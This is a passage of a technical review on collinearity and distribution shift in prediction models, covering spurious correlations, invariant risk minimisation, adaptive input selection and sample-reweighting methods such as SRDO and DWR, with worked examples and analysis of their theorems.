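Averaged over methods and relations, stronger training collinearity did not worsen predictions when the correlations stayed the same or changed slightly. When the correlations changed only at high values or vanished, predictions became much worse and more variable as training collinearity increased. The error formula likely explains the difference. In the house example, lowering the correlation from 0.99 to 0.98 doubles the variance along the thin direction but raises the OLS error only from 0.060 to 0.069.

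Few of the methods predicted well when trained on highly collinear data and tested on data with no correlations between the inputs. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, was among the best, as was dropping one of any two inputs with a correlation above a threshold. Several methods designed for collinearity, which merge correlated inputs into combined variables, did no better than ordinary regression.

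This simulation shows that coefficient errors stay hidden until the correlations change, but it doesn't show that a small misspecification b(x) produces such errors. The standard regression started with squares and interactions of all the inputs, so it could represent every true relation. Its coefficient errors came from noise and from selecting the wrong member of a correlated group.

Feng, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Collinearity in ecological niche modeling*, studied Maxent, a widely used program that estimates where a species is likely to occur from recorded sightings and the local climate. They used it on real species, 22 North American carnivores and nine Australian marsupials. About 80% of the recent Maxent papers they examined never mentioned collinearity or correlation between variables.

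The researchers divided each species' records into four parts, trained the model on three and tested it on the fourth. In one version the parts were interspersed across the species' range, and in the other they were separate geographical blocks, so the model had to predict for a new area. The researchers chose inputs from 19 climate variables, either at random or with no two having a correlation above 0.7, and repeated each type of selection ten times.

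Excluding highly correlated variables had no significant effect on performance, which the authors attribute to Maxent's built-in handling of redundant variables. Performance in new areas fell when the correlations changed between the training and test regions, and when the climate was unlike that in the training data. The lack of benefit from excluding variables is in tension with the simulation by Dormann and colleagues, where the same strategy did well, although they tested other models and removed the correlations completely.

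The finding about changed correlations is observational, and regions that differ in their climate correlations may also differ in other ways that affect a species, such as competitors or barriers to movement. Feng and colleagues' measure of change is also crude for this purpose because it averages the absolute differences between correlation coefficients. A fall from 0.99 to 0.89 therefore counts the same as a fall from 0.10 to 0, although for two standardised inputs the eigenvalue ratio is 11 in the first case and 1.1 in the second.

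### Detecting a change in correlations

Many checks for distribution shift look at one input at a time, so they can miss a change in the correlations between inputs. In the house example, area and number of rooms each have the same bell-shaped distribution at every correlation in the table. Comparing their means, variances or histograms with the training data would show no change, even when the error had risen from 0.060 to 0.72. Buja and colleagues warn of a similar problem when comparing studies that report only separate summaries of each input.

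Watching the model's predictions doesn't help much either. When the correlation falls from 0.99 to 0, the standard deviation of the OLS predictions rises only from 1.00 to 1.07.

The analyst has to check the inputs jointly. One way is to compute the largest eigenvalue of Σ_train⁻¹Σ_test, which can be done before any new prices are known. Because this eigenvalue tends to exceed 1 by chance in small samples, it helps to compare it with the values from random splits of the training data. The analyst can also train a classifier to tell new houses from old ones. A classifier that used only the gap between standardised area and rooms would rank a random house from the uncorrelated town above a random training house 94% of the time, while one that used a single input would do no better than chance.

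Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, proposes comparing feature attributions, which divide each prediction among the inputs. He reports that changes in the attributions revealed altered model behaviour more sensitively than changes in the data did. For a linear model with a standard form of attribution, an input's share is its coefficient times its difference from its average. If only the correlations change, the distribution of each share therefore stays the same, and the analyst again has to compare the shares jointly.

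All of these checks measure how much an error could affect the predictions. An eigenvalue of 100 means that an error along the thin direction would add 100 times as much to the loss as it did in training, but we need some prices from the new town to find out whether the model has such an error.

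## How spurious correlations enter the model through collinear inputs

In the house example, floor area and number of rooms both affect price, so the coefficient error only moved weight from one real influence to another. If one of two collinear inputs has no effect on the outcome, the same kind of error gives that input a nonzero weight, and the model then relies on a spurious correlation.

### Standing in for an omitted term

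Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift*, derive how this happens. They divide the inputs into stable variables S and unstable variables V, assume that the data include every stable variable, and write the outcome as

Y = Sβ_S + g(S) + Vβ_V + ε, where β_V = 0.

The term g(S) contains the curvature and interactions that a linear model leaves out. It is the misspecification error b(x), written as a function of the stable variables only.

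Now suppose an analyst regresses Y on S and V and leaves out g(S). Take one variable of each kind, both with mean zero, and unlimited data. If e_V and e_S are the errors in the two OLS coefficients, the equations of Kuang and colleagues become

e_V = (E[Vg] − E[VS] × e_S) / E[V²]

e_S = (E[Sg] − E[VS] × e_V) / E[S²].

V gains weight through its correlation with the omitted g(S), and also through its correlation with S if the coefficient on S is wrong. Since each error depends on the other, they have to be solved together:

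e_V = (E[S²]E[Vg] − E[VS]E[Sg]) / (E[S²]E[V²] − E[VS]²).

This weight is the covariance of g(S) with the part of V that S cannot predict linearly, divided by the variance of that part. Under strong collinearity, that variance is small, so the weight can be large.

The solution shows that the coefficient on V is biased only if V helps to predict g(S) once the linear effect of S is accounted for. Kuang and colleagues write that it is biased if V is correlated with g(S) or with S, but correlation with S isn't enough. In the power socket example, if owners add a few sockets at random to those that the building code prescribes, the count is almost collinear with the number of rooms but contains no information about the premium for large rooms, so OLS gives it no weight. If the code also requires extra sockets in large rooms, the count does contain that information, and OLS uses it.

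### A reversed correlation

Let S be a standard normal variable and let

Y = S + 0.1h, with h = (S³ − 3S)/√6.

The cubic term h has mean zero, variance one and no correlation with S. The best straight line in S is therefore S itself, with a root-mean-square error of 0.1. In the training data,

V = S + 0.1h + u,

where u is independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. V has a correlation of 0.994 with S and only 0.10 with h.

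The difference V − S equals 0.1h + u, and the missing curve makes up 80% of its variance. OLS therefore predicts Y as S + 0.8(V − S), which gives V a weight of 0.8 and S a weight of 0.2. This reduces the error from 0.1 to 0.045. In the equation for e_V, only 0.01 of V's weight comes from its direct correlation with the missing curve. The other 0.79 comes through S, whose coefficient has fallen by 0.8.

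These errors of +0.8 and −0.8 form a vector of length 1.13. The limit from Shen and colleagues is 1.27 here if we replace δ with the standard deviation of the omitted term, because h has no largest value.

Suppose that in a new environment V equals −S plus the same noise u. The fitted model predicts −0.6S + 0.8u, although Y still rises with S. The model's error is 1.6, about 36 times the training error, while the error of a regression on S alone stays at 0.1.

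The damage depends on how noisy V is:

| Standard deviation of u | Correlation of V with S | Weight on V | Training error | Error after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 1.98 |
| 0.05 | 0.994 | 0.80 | 0.045 | 1.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.50 | 0.071 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.04 | 0.098 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A correlation of 0.89 is well above the common threshold of 0.7, but the reversal does little harm because the noise in V masks the missing curve.

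V can also gain some weight without collinearity. If V were h + u, it would be uncorrelated with S, but OLS would still give it a weight of 0.1 because V nearly duplicates the missing curve. If V then changed sign, the error would rise to only 0.2. Collinearity turns a small spurious weight into a large one. Kuang and colleagues show that E[Vg] and E[VS] are both zero if the inputs are mutually independent with mean zero, which is why their method reweights the training samples.

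### When a better model would be enough

Y is the same function of S in both environments, so the distribution of Y given all the inputs does not change, and this is covariate shift.

A correctly specified model can therefore avoid the problem. If the analyst adds h as a third input, OLS with unlimited data gives V a weight of zero. With limited data, collinearity still makes that weight uncertain. If the outcome also has noise with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the weight on V is 0.2 with 10,000 samples and 0.02 with a million. After the reversal, an estimated weight of 0.2 would add an error of about 0.4.

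A flexible model that must learn the curve from data also needs overlap between the training inputs and the shifted ones. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization*, assume that every combination of individually possible input values has positive density in the training distribution. The example technically satisfies this assumption because normal noise is unbounded. But when S is 1, V is close to 0.92 in training and close to −1 after the reversal, a gap of 38 standard deviations of the noise, so no real training sample would contain a point like those seen after the reversal. A neural network could fit the training data equally well by following S or V, and there would be no way to tell from those data which was right.

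### When the outcome relation changes

Colored MNIST is probably the best-known demonstration of a spurious correlation, but its cause is different. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built it from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a random quarter of the labels. Finally, they coloured each image red or green according to its label, but reversed the colour for 20% of images in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

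A neural network trained to minimise average training error correctly classified 87.4% of training images and 17.1% of test images. A model that identified every digit correctly without using colour would score 75% on both. Invariant risk minimisation, a method for learning features whose relation to the label is the same in every training environment, reached 66.9% on the test images.

Colour depends on the final label, including the random flips. No function of the digit's shape can predict those flips, so colour is informative even for a model that recognises shapes perfectly. In the notation of Kuang and colleagues, colour is correlated with the noise ε rather than with an omitted g(S), which violates their assumption that V adds nothing once S is known.

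In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) calculate how much the relation between the inputs and the label changes across environments. If an image's shape indicates label 1 and its colour indicates label 0, the probability that its label is 1 is 25% in one training environment, 43% in the other and 96% in the test environment. Because this relation changes, the shift isn't covariate shift. The inputs are also hardly collinear. If the two classes are about equally common, shape and colour have a correlation of only about 0.35 in the pooled training data, which corresponds to a variance inflation factor of 1.1.

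*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the coloured-digit task to two binary inputs, one for shape and one for colour, which removes any error from misreading digits. A model trained in the ordinary way still relies on colour and is wrong 90% of the time when the colour correlation flips, so a better image model would not help.

The same thing happens in a linear model of the correct form. In an example by Arjovsky and colleagues, X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, with noise added at each step. If X₁ and the noise in Y both have variance 10 and the noise in X₂ has variance 1, the best predictor puts a weight of 0.91 on X₂ and 0.09 on X₁. The model omits no term that X₂ could replace. X₂ gets most of the weight because it predicts Y more accurately than X₁ does, which holds only as long as X₂ is generated in the same way.

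Ahuja and colleagues also made a version of Colored MNIST with true covariate shift. They left the labels unflipped and assigned colours at random, then kept most images whose colour matched the label and few of the others. In the test environment they did the opposite. The correlation between colour and label was as strong as in the original, but the shape now determined the label everywhere. The table gives the test error of ordinary training:

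| Training images | Covariate-shift version | Original version |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47% | 78% |
| 10,000 | 16% | 75% |
| 60,000 | 8% | 72% |

More data nearly solved the covariate-shift version but made little difference in the original. The covariate-shift version had enough overlap because its training set included some images with the "wrong" colour.

An imperfect image model can use a visible mark much as OLS uses V. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) put a translucent watermark on 80% of dog photographs and 20% of cat photographs. The animal was visible either way, so a perfect classifier would have gained nothing from the watermark. Each network's score was the probability that it rated a random dog image as more dog-like than a random cat image. Networks trained on these photographs scored 0.92 on similar ones, compared with 0.90 for networks trained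 and tested without watermarks. The networks trained with watermarks fell to 0.79 on test images where half of each species had the mark.

Whether the relation between inputs and outcome is likely to change depends on where the outcomes come from, as Arjovsky and colleagues discuss in a dialogue at the end of their paper. If people label photographs by looking at them, the label depends on the picture, and similar annotators will label it similarly elsewhere. If the input is an X-ray and the outcome is a tumour biopsy result, the outcome comes from the biopsy rather than the picture, and its relation to the X-ray may vary between environments. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that many image benchmarks are of the first kind, which may be one reason ordinary training does well on them.

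### Stable variables and direct causes

Kuang and colleagues describe stable variables as inputs whose causal effect on the outcome is the same in every environment. Xu and colleagues note that stable variables and direct causes coincide when the outcome equals f(S) plus noise that is independent of all the inputs. The two can differ in other settings.

An input caused by the outcome can be a stable predictor of it. If estate agents charge 2% of the sale price everywhere, their fee predicts the price perfectly in every town, although it doesn't cause the price. Suppose some agencies also add a fixed charge that is unrelated to the price. A model then needs the charge as an input to calculate the price from the fee. Clark and colleagues call such an input a suppressor. Its weight in the model remains appropriate as long as agencies calculate fees in the same way.

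*Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (2019) defines the "stable blanket" of an outcome in a causal graph as its direct causes, the direct effects that remain stable across environments, and the other direct causes of those effects. The stable blanket includes all the direct effects if nothing changes between environments, and shrinks to the direct causes if environments can change every variable except the outcome. Similarly, *Invariant Risk Minimization* shows that a predictor must use only the direct causes to stay optimal under every intervention that preserves the expected outcome given its causes. *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (2026) describes the stable blanket as the smallest set of inputs, out of those that the relevant interventions do not affect, that keeps the information needed for stable prediction.

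A direct cause of the outcome can also be unnecessary for predicting its expected value. Xu and colleagues require only that the stable variables give the same expected outcome as the full set of inputs. If a remote location made house prices more variable without changing their average, location would be a direct cause of the price, but a model of the average price could leave it out.

Finally, a direct cause can be an unstable predictor if another cause is missing from the data. Suppose buyers pay more for quiet streets, but the data don't include noise levels. In one town the large houses are on quiet streets, and in another they are on busy ones. Floor area has the same effect on price in both towns, but the expected price of a house with a given floor area differs between them. Kuang and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the analyst observes all the stable variables.

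### The case for keeping unstable variables

When some causes are missing from the data, there is good reason not to discard unstable variables automatically. In *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, Zuo and Wang (2026) cite several studies in which models restricted to causal or invariant inputs did no better than models that used all inputs, even when the test environments differed substantially from the training environments. They argue that non-causal inputs often serve as proxies for unmeasured causes. They also cite an explanation less favourable to non-causal inputs, which is that many benchmarks do not disrupt the spurious correlations that ordinary training exploits.

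Their main example has two causes, C₁ and C₂, of which the analyst observes only C₂:

Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise, and X = C₁ − C₂ + noise.

All the causes and noise terms are independent with variance 1. X does not affect Y, but it contains information about C₁. A regression on C₂ alone has a mean squared error of 2. Adding X lowers the error to 1.5, while a better functional form for C₂ would not lower it at all.

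With the coefficients fixed, dropping X is better than keeping it once its noise variance exceeds 3. The best set of inputs therefore depends on the environment.

Zuo and Wang propose an algorithm that chooses the inputs separately for each environment. It fits one predictor to the pooled training data for each candidate set of inputs and measures every predictor's error in every training environment. It then learns a rule that relates those errors to simple properties of the inputs, such as their standard deviations and correlations. In a new environment, it computes the same properties, which requires no outcome data, and uses the rule to select one predictor or average several. The algorithm doesn't require knowing which inputs are causes, but it needs a batch of inputs from each new environment, and it can learn when to drop a proxy only if the proxy fails in some of the training environments.

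Zuo and Wang tested it in a simulation and on two real datasets. In the simulation, environments differed in the mean of C₁ or in the amount of noise added to C₂ or X. One real dataset contains hourly bike-share rentals in Washington, D.C., with four weather variables as inputs and each of 730 days as an environment. The other contains census data on the incomes of about 1.66 million people, with 590 input columns and 51 environments, mostly US states. Trying every set of inputs was impractical for the census data, so they used a version that learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each column.

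They also compared the algorithm with a contextual predictor, a linear model in which every coefficient can vary with the properties of the environment. The table shows mean squared errors, which are comparable only within a column:

| Method | Simulation | Bike sharing | Census income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares on all inputs | 2.29 | 35.08 | 0.6165 |
| Observed cause only | 3.38 | – | – |
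| Invariant causal prediction | – | 47.44 | – |
| Adaptive input selection | 2.11 | 33.78 | 0.6140 |
| Contextual predictor | 1.81 | 30.37 | 0.6134 |

Discarding the proxy altogether was clearly a mistake in the simulation. Invariant causal prediction keeps only inputs whose relation to the outcome passes a test of invariance. On the bike data, it found no acceptable set of inputs and predicted the average instead. Adaptive selection improved on least squares by about 4% on the bike data and by 0.4% on the census data. The census gain is small compared with the variation between groups of states.

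The contextual predictor was at least as accurate as adaptive selection in all three comparisons, but it is more fragile. With eight irrelevant inputs added to the simulation, its error rose to 3.02, compared with 2.15 for adaptive selection. When Zuo and Wang replaced its learned summary of each state's census data with a fixed one, its error almost doubled to 1.18, mainly because Alaska was so unlike the training states. Adaptive selection's error with the fixed summary was still 0.6152. However, adaptive selection did worse than always keeping the proxy when the simulation had very noisy outcomes and only five observations per training environment, with an error of 3.96 compared with 3.34.

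### Shifts that look identical

Some shifts affect the inputs in the same way but call for opposite decisions. Suppose extra noise with variance 8 enters either the unobserved cause C₁ or the proxy X. Both changes raise the variance of X from 3 to 11 and leave its covariance with C₂ the same. In this normal model, the joint distribution of C₂ and X is then identical in the two environments. With the coefficients from the unshifted data, the mean squared errors are:

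| Source of the extra noise | Using C₂ and X | Using C₂ only |
|---|---|---|
| Unobserved cause C₁ | 3.5 | 10 |
| Proxy X | 3.5 | 2 |

X becomes more useful if the extra variation comes from C₁, but the model should drop X if the variation comes from X itself. No rule that uses only the inputs can make the right choice in both environments, and the contextual predictor has the same limitation. A change in the mean of C₁ is ambiguous in the same way, because it looks the same as an equal change in the mean of X. In Zuo and Wang's simulations of both pairs of shifts, the error of adaptive selection fell between the errors of always keeping X and always dropping it.

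They suggest using outside knowledge about which changes are likely, such as whether someone has altered how X is measured. Observed outcomes from the new environment would also help, since the model with C₂ alone has an error five times as large in one case as in the other.

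## Reweighting the training data to remove dependence among inputs

A training sample in which floor area and number of rooms have a correlation of 0.99 still contains a few houses with unusually large or small rooms. An analyst can give those houses more weight so that the weighted sample resembles one from a town where the two inputs are less correlated. Weighted least squares then fits the linear model by multiplying each house's squared error by its weight and minimising the average.

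### Choosing a target distribution

Importance weighting is the standard way to make one population resemble another. As Xu and colleagues describe it, the analyst first estimates the ratio

w(x) = p_test(x) / p_train(x)

for each training point, where p_test and p_train are the densities of the inputs in the two populations, and then fits the model with these weights. Under covariate shift, the weighted average error over the training population equals the plain average error over the test population. With enough data, the fitted coefficients are therefore the best ones for the test population.

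This requires a sample of inputs from the test population. An analyst who doesn't know where the model will be used has no such sample and needs a different target distribution. Shen et al. and Kuang et al. both choose one in which the inputs are independent of each other. Shen et al. choose it because it raises γ, which lowers the upper bound δ/γ on the slope error. Kuang et al. choose it because unstable variables can then no longer serve as proxies for an omitted term.

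Independence is also a reasonable compromise in the house example, because the model fitted in the town where the inputs are uncorrelated predicts fairly well in the other towns too.

The weights must average 1 and should depend only on the inputs. Multiplying the joint density p(x)p(y|x) by w(x) changes how common each kind of house is but not the distribution of prices for that kind of house.

### SRDO: weights from a classifier

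Shen and colleagues call their algorithm the Sample Reweighted Decorrelation Operator (SRDO). It works as follows:

1. Build a second table with as many rows as the training data. Fill each column by drawing values at random from the same column of the real table, separately for every column.
2. Label the shuffled rows 1 and the real rows 0, and train a classifier to estimate the probability that a row with inputs x is a shuffled one.
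3. Give each real row a weight equal to the classifier's odds, meaning the probability of "shuffled" divided by the probability of "real".
4. Divide all the weights by their average, so that they average 1.
5. Fit the prediction model to the real rows with these weights.

Shuffling each column separately keeps its distribution but removes the dependence between columns. A row with a large area and few rooms is therefore much more common in the shuffled table than in the real one. If a classifier trained to tell shuffled rows from real ones gives such a row an 80% chance of being shuffled, the odds are 4 to 1, so the row gets four times the weight of a row given a 50% chance.

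The odds are the right weights because of Bayes' theorem. With equal numbers of shuffled and real rows, the correct odds at x are the density of shuffled rows there divided by the density of real rows, or

w(x) = p(x₁)p(x₂)…p(xₚ) / p(x₁, x₂, …, xₚ).

The numerator is the density the inputs would have if they were independent and each kept its own distribution.

The classifier has to be able to use combinations of inputs. A logistic regression on area and rooms alone would give every house a weight of 1, because each column has the same distribution in both tables. For normal inputs, the logarithm of the correct weight contains the squares of the inputs and their product, so a logistic regression would need those terms too. Xu and colleagues instead use a small neural network with two hidden layers.

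Researchers in causal inference use almost the same procedure. *Permutation Weighting* (Arbour, Dimmery and Sondhi, 2019) estimates the effect of a treatment from data in which treated and untreated people differ. It trains a standard binary classifier to find weights that make the treatment independent of people's other characteristics. The paper bounds the bias and variance of the estimate in terms of the classifier's excess risk, roughly how far its loss is above the lowest possible. The task is easier in one respect than SRDO's, because the other characteristics may stay correlated with each other, while SRDO tries to make every input independent of all the rest.

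Shen and colleagues also adapt SRDO to logistic regression. Samples whose predicted probability p is near one half already have the most influence on a logistic model, because the curvature of its loss is proportional to p(1 − p). They therefore estimate p with an approximate first fit and divide the classifier's odds by p(1 − p), so that the inputs are uncorrelated when the weights and the curvature are combined. They suggest ignoring samples that the first fit predicts with high confidence, since these would get extreme weights.

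### DWR: weights that minimise covariances

Decorrelated Weighting Regression (DWR), by Kuang and colleagues, has no classifier. It treats the weight of each training sample as a free number and looks for weights that make the weighted covariance of every pair of inputs small. The decorrelation loss is the sum over pairs of

(average of w·xⱼ·xₖ − average of w·xⱼ × average of w·xₖ)².

Many sets of weights can bring this loss to zero. In *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) study a version that also sets the weighted means to zero. They show that if any exact solution exists, there are infinitely many once n exceeds p(p + 1)/2 + 1. This threshold is the number of conditions the weights must meet: one for each pair of inputs, one for each mean, and one for the sum of the weights. With ten inputs, for example, the weights on 2,000 samples must meet only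 56 conditions.

Kuang and colleagues use this freedom to keep the weights as even as possible. Their full algorithm minimises the weighted squared error of the regression, over weights and coefficients together, subject to these limits:

- the decorrelation loss stays below a threshold
- the average squared weight stays below a threshold, so that no few samples dominate
- the average weight stays close to 1, which rules out setting all the weights to zero
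- no weight is negative
- the absolute values of the coefficients add up to less than a threshold.

The algorithm starts with all weights at 1 and all coefficients at 0. In each round it adjusts the weights by gradient descent with the coefficients fixed, then adjusts the coefficients with the weights fixed, and it stops when the loss converges. The time per round grows with np².

When the algorithm fits the weights and coefficients jointly, it can reduce the weighted squared error by giving less weight to samples that the linear model fits badly, which tend to be those where b(x) or the noise is large. The weights then depend on the outcome as well as the inputs, so they can change the expected outcome at a given x. Xu and colleagues analyse only weights that depend on the inputs alone, and their experiments use a version of DWR that learns the weights without the regression error.

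### Why zero correlation is a weaker goal

DWR removes linear correlation, but uncorrelated inputs can still be dependent. In the earlier case where V is the missing cubic term h plus a little noise, S and V are uncorrelated, so DWR can leave every weight at 1, and V then keeps its coefficient of 0.1.

Kuang and colleagues note that two inputs xⱼ and xₖ are fully independent only if the average of xⱼᵃxₖᵇ equals the average of xⱼᵃ times the average of xₖᵇ for all powers a and b. Since no algorithm can enforce infinitely many conditions, they use only the first powers and suggest adding a few higher ones. In the example, a condition on S³ and V would expose the dependence.

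Conditions on pairs of variables can miss dependence among three, whatever powers of the variables they include. Let S₁ and S₂ be independent fair coin flips with values +1 and −1, and let V equal their product 90% of the time and the negative of their product otherwise. Any two of these three variables are independent. But if the outcome depends on the product S₁S₂ and a linear model omits that term, OLS gives V weight because V is a good substitute for it.

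Even when both inputs are stable, weights can also remove a correlation by reducing the larger variance instead of increasing the smaller one, which leaves the slope error unchanged. In the house example, the variance is 1.99 along the direction of overall size and 0.01 along the direction of room size. An analyst could weight houses of average size so heavily that the first variance also fell to 0.01. Area and rooms would then have zero correlation, but room size would vary no more than before, so the slope error would still be 0.80.

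Keeping the weights as even as possible does little to prevent this. Among all weights that remove the correlation and keep both means at zero, those with the smallest average square fall mostly on houses of average size, and they reduce the slope error only from 0.80 to about 0.66. SRDO's target avoids this problem because it preserves the distribution of each input, so it has a variance of 1 in every direction.

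### Which inputs keep a coefficient

Xu and colleagues analyse what reweighting achieves when it works perfectly. They define the minimal stable variable set as a set of inputs S with

E[Y | S] = E[Y | all inputs],

from which no input can be dropped without breaking the equality. They prove that there is only one such set under their overlap condition. Without overlap there can be several. If one column of the data duplicates another, for example, a model can use either.

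The definition suits regression with squared error and binary classification, where the best prediction depends only on the expected outcome. Xu and colleagues caution that it may not apply when there are more than two classes.

By their Theorem 5.1, if the weights make all the inputs mutually independent with mean zero, weighted least squares with unlimited data gives a coefficient of zero to every input outside the minimal stable variable set.

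The proof is short. Write E_w for an average over the weighted population. The coefficients of weighted least squares without an intercept are

β = Σ_w⁻¹ E_w[XY], where Σ_w = E_w[XXᵀ].

For two different inputs, independence and zero means give E_w[XᵢXⱼ] = E_w[Xᵢ]E_w[Xⱼ] = 0. The matrix Σ_w is therefore diagonal, and each coefficient depends on its own input alone:

βᵢ = E_w[XᵢY] / E_w[Xᵢ²].

Now suppose Xᵢ is outside the minimal stable variable set. The expected outcome given all the inputs is then some function f of the other inputs, X₋ᵢ. Since the weights depend only on the inputs, they don't change this expected outcome, and so

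E_w[XᵢY] = E_w[Xᵢ f(X₋ᵢ)] = E_w[Xᵢ] × E_w[f(X₋ᵢ)] = 0.

The middle step holds because Xᵢ is jointly independent of all the other inputs, and the last holds because Xᵢ has zero mean. The coefficient βᵢ is therefore zero. If the regression has an intercept, covariances replace the averages of products, and the means no longer matter.

The function f can have any shape, so the analyst doesn't need to know the model's correct form to remove the unstable variables. The proof also shows why linear decorrelation isn't enough. Linear decorrelation makes Σ_w diagonal, but Xᵢ can be uncorrelated with every other input and still correlated with a nonlinear function of them.

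### What the other theorems leave open

Theorem 5.2 shows that, for each input in the minimal stable variable set, some set of independence weights gives that input a nonzero coefficient. It doesn't guarantee that SRDO or DWR will find those weights, or that a single set of weights will give all these inputs nonzero coefficients at once.

As stated, the theorem also has a counterexample. Let Y = X₁X₂, so that both inputs are needed to predict Y. Under any weights that make them independent with mean zero,

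E_w[X₁Y] = E_w[X₁²] × E_w[X₂] = 0,

and the same holds for X₂. Both coefficients are zero whatever the weights. The proof in the paper chooses the weighted distribution without imposing the zero means that the definition requires. With an intercept and unrestricted means the problem disappears, since the coefficient on X₁ is then the weighted mean of X₂, which need not be zero.

SRDO reweights the training data toward one particular distribution. Under that distribution, an input with a symmetric, U-shaped effect gets a coefficient of zero if its own distribution is symmetric. Outdoor temperature that raises energy use at both extremes is an ordinary example, although Xu and colleagues describe failures to identify a stable input as very rare. A zero coefficient is therefore weak evidence that an input is useless, and an analyst who used the coefficients to select inputs for a more flexible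 model could discard a useful one.

Theorem 5.3 deals with limited data and imperfect weights. It bounds the squared distance between the estimated coefficients and those that the exact weights would give with unlimited data. Without constants and minor terms, and with small errors in the weights, the bound is of the order of

(w_max / n) × (σ²p/Λ + B²C²/Λ²) + ε²M/Λ².

Here w_max is the largest estimated weight, Λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_w, B is the maximum length of an input vector, and C is the maximum error of the weighted linear fit. The mean squared error of the estimated weights is ε², and M is a constant that depends on the exact weights. The first term shrinks as the sample grows. The second shrinks only if the estimated weights become more accurate, so a larger sample won't compensate for a classifier that has the wrong form.

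### The house example with ideal weights

With exact independence weights and unlimited data, the two house inputs are uncorrelated standard normal variables in the weighted population. The fitted model is therefore the one OLS would find in the uncorrelated town, with coefficients of 0.56 for area and 0.44 for rooms. The table gives the root-mean-square error of each model in new data, apart from noise:

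| Correlation in new data | OLS | Ideal weights | Stable linear part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.060 | 0.094 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.081 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.060 | 0.10 |
| −0.99 | 1.05 | 0.069 | 0.10 |

Reweighting raises the error from $6,000 to $9,400 for houses like those in the training data, but lowers it from $72,000 to $6,000 in the town where the inputs are uncorrelated. An analyst who validates on held-out data from the training distribution sees only the increase.

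Ideal weights would also solve the earlier example of a reversed correlation, in which V = S + 0.1h + u is correlated with both S and the missing curve. By Theorem 5.1, they give V a coefficient of 0 and S a coefficient of 1. With these weights, the error rises from 0.045 to 0.1 in the training environment but falls from 1.6 to 0.1 in the environment where the correlation is reversed.

These figures assume weights that no real sample could supply. At a correlation of 0.99, about 69% of the target population lies more than four training standard deviations from the average along the thin direction, but only about 6 in 100,000 training houses are that far out.

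### The cost in noise

Uneven weights make estimates noisier because a few samples determine most of the result. The usual measure of this lost precision is the effective sample size. When the weights average 1, it equals the sample size n divided by the average squared weight, E[w²]. If E[w²] is 4, 10,000 weighted houses give about as much precision as 2,500 equally weighted ones.

Shen and colleagues give the total coefficient error as the order of

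δ/γ_w + σ√E[w²] / (γ_w√n),

where γ_w is the standard deviation of the weighted inputs along the direction in which they vary least. With equal weights this is the earlier formula for OLS. Reweighting raises γ_w, which reduces the bias in the first term. It also raises E[w²], so the noise term usually grows. Shen and colleagues conclude that the method involves a trade-off when n is not large.

Two inputs with only two possible values each show the cost at its simplest. Code the values as −1 and +1, equally common, and let the correlation be r. The two inputs match in a share (1 + r)/2 of the samples, and independence requires a share of one half. The weights are therefore 1/(1 + r) for matching samples and 1/(1 − r) for the others, which gives

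E[w²] = 1/(1 − r²).

This is the variance inflation factor, which is about 50 at a correlation of 0.99, so 10,000 samples have an effective size of about 200. The reduction is large but finite, so a large enough dataset can make up for it.

### Combinations that never occur

Reweighting can make a rare combination of inputs more common, but it can't create one that is missing from the data. Suppose a town has every combination of house size (small or large) and room count (few or many) except large houses with few rooms. If size and room count were independent, the share of large houses with few rooms would be the share of large houses times the share of houses with few rooms, which is positive, but the weighted share is zero whatever the weights.

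Linear decorrelation fails here too. With these two-valued inputs, the covariance is proportional to the weighted share of large houses with many rooms times the weighted share of small houses with few. It is zero only if one of those groups gets no weight, and then one of the two inputs no longer varies. Reweighting can't remove an exact linear relation either. If every house had exactly one room per 20 square metres, the same would be true in the weighted data, and γ_w would stay at zero.

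With continuous inputs, a gap in the data can rule out independence but still allow a correlation of zero. For example, points spread evenly over a disc are uncorrelated, although a large value of one coordinate limits the range of the other. In such cases DWR can achieve zero correlation even though SRDO can't achieve independence, but Theorem 5.1 no longer applies.

Shen and colleagues' Proposition 2 shows that, under two conditions, there are weights that bring every weighted covariance as close to zero as desired, with probability as close to 1 as desired, if the sample is large enough. The first condition is that each input has its own range and every combination of values within those ranges can occur. The second is that the ratio of the uniform density over these combinations to the training density lies between two positive constants.

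The proof uses the ratio itself as the weight. Inputs that are uniform on a box are independent, so the weighted covariances are exactly zero in the population and, by the law of large numbers, nearly zero in a large sample. SRDO's target instead keeps the distribution of each column. Kuang and colleagues similarly prove that, with SRDO's ratio, weights computed from smoothed density estimates bring the decorrelation loss to zero as the sample grows, if the number of inputs stays fixed.

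Even when the covariances between pairs of inputs are all small, γ_w can be small if there are many inputs. If the inputs are standardised in the weighted data and no pair has a correlation above ξ in absolute value, the smallest eigenvalue is at least 1 − (p − 1)ξ. For the 16 inputs in the King County data, this bound is 0.85 when ξ is 0.01 and 0.25 when ξ is 0.05. When ξ is above 1/15, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative, because a covariance matrix cannot have negative eigenvalues.

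### Normal inputs and the limit at 0.5

Two normal inputs satisfy the overlap condition at any correlation below 1, but the independence weights can still have infinite variance.

Let both inputs be standard normal with correlation ρ. The average squared weight is the integral of the squared target density divided by the training density. The exponent of the integrand is −½xᵀMx, where M = 2I − R⁻¹ and R is the correlation matrix. The eigenvalues of R are 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ, so those of M are (1 + 2ρ)/(1 + ρ) and (1 − 2ρ)/(1 − ρ). If both are positive, the integral is

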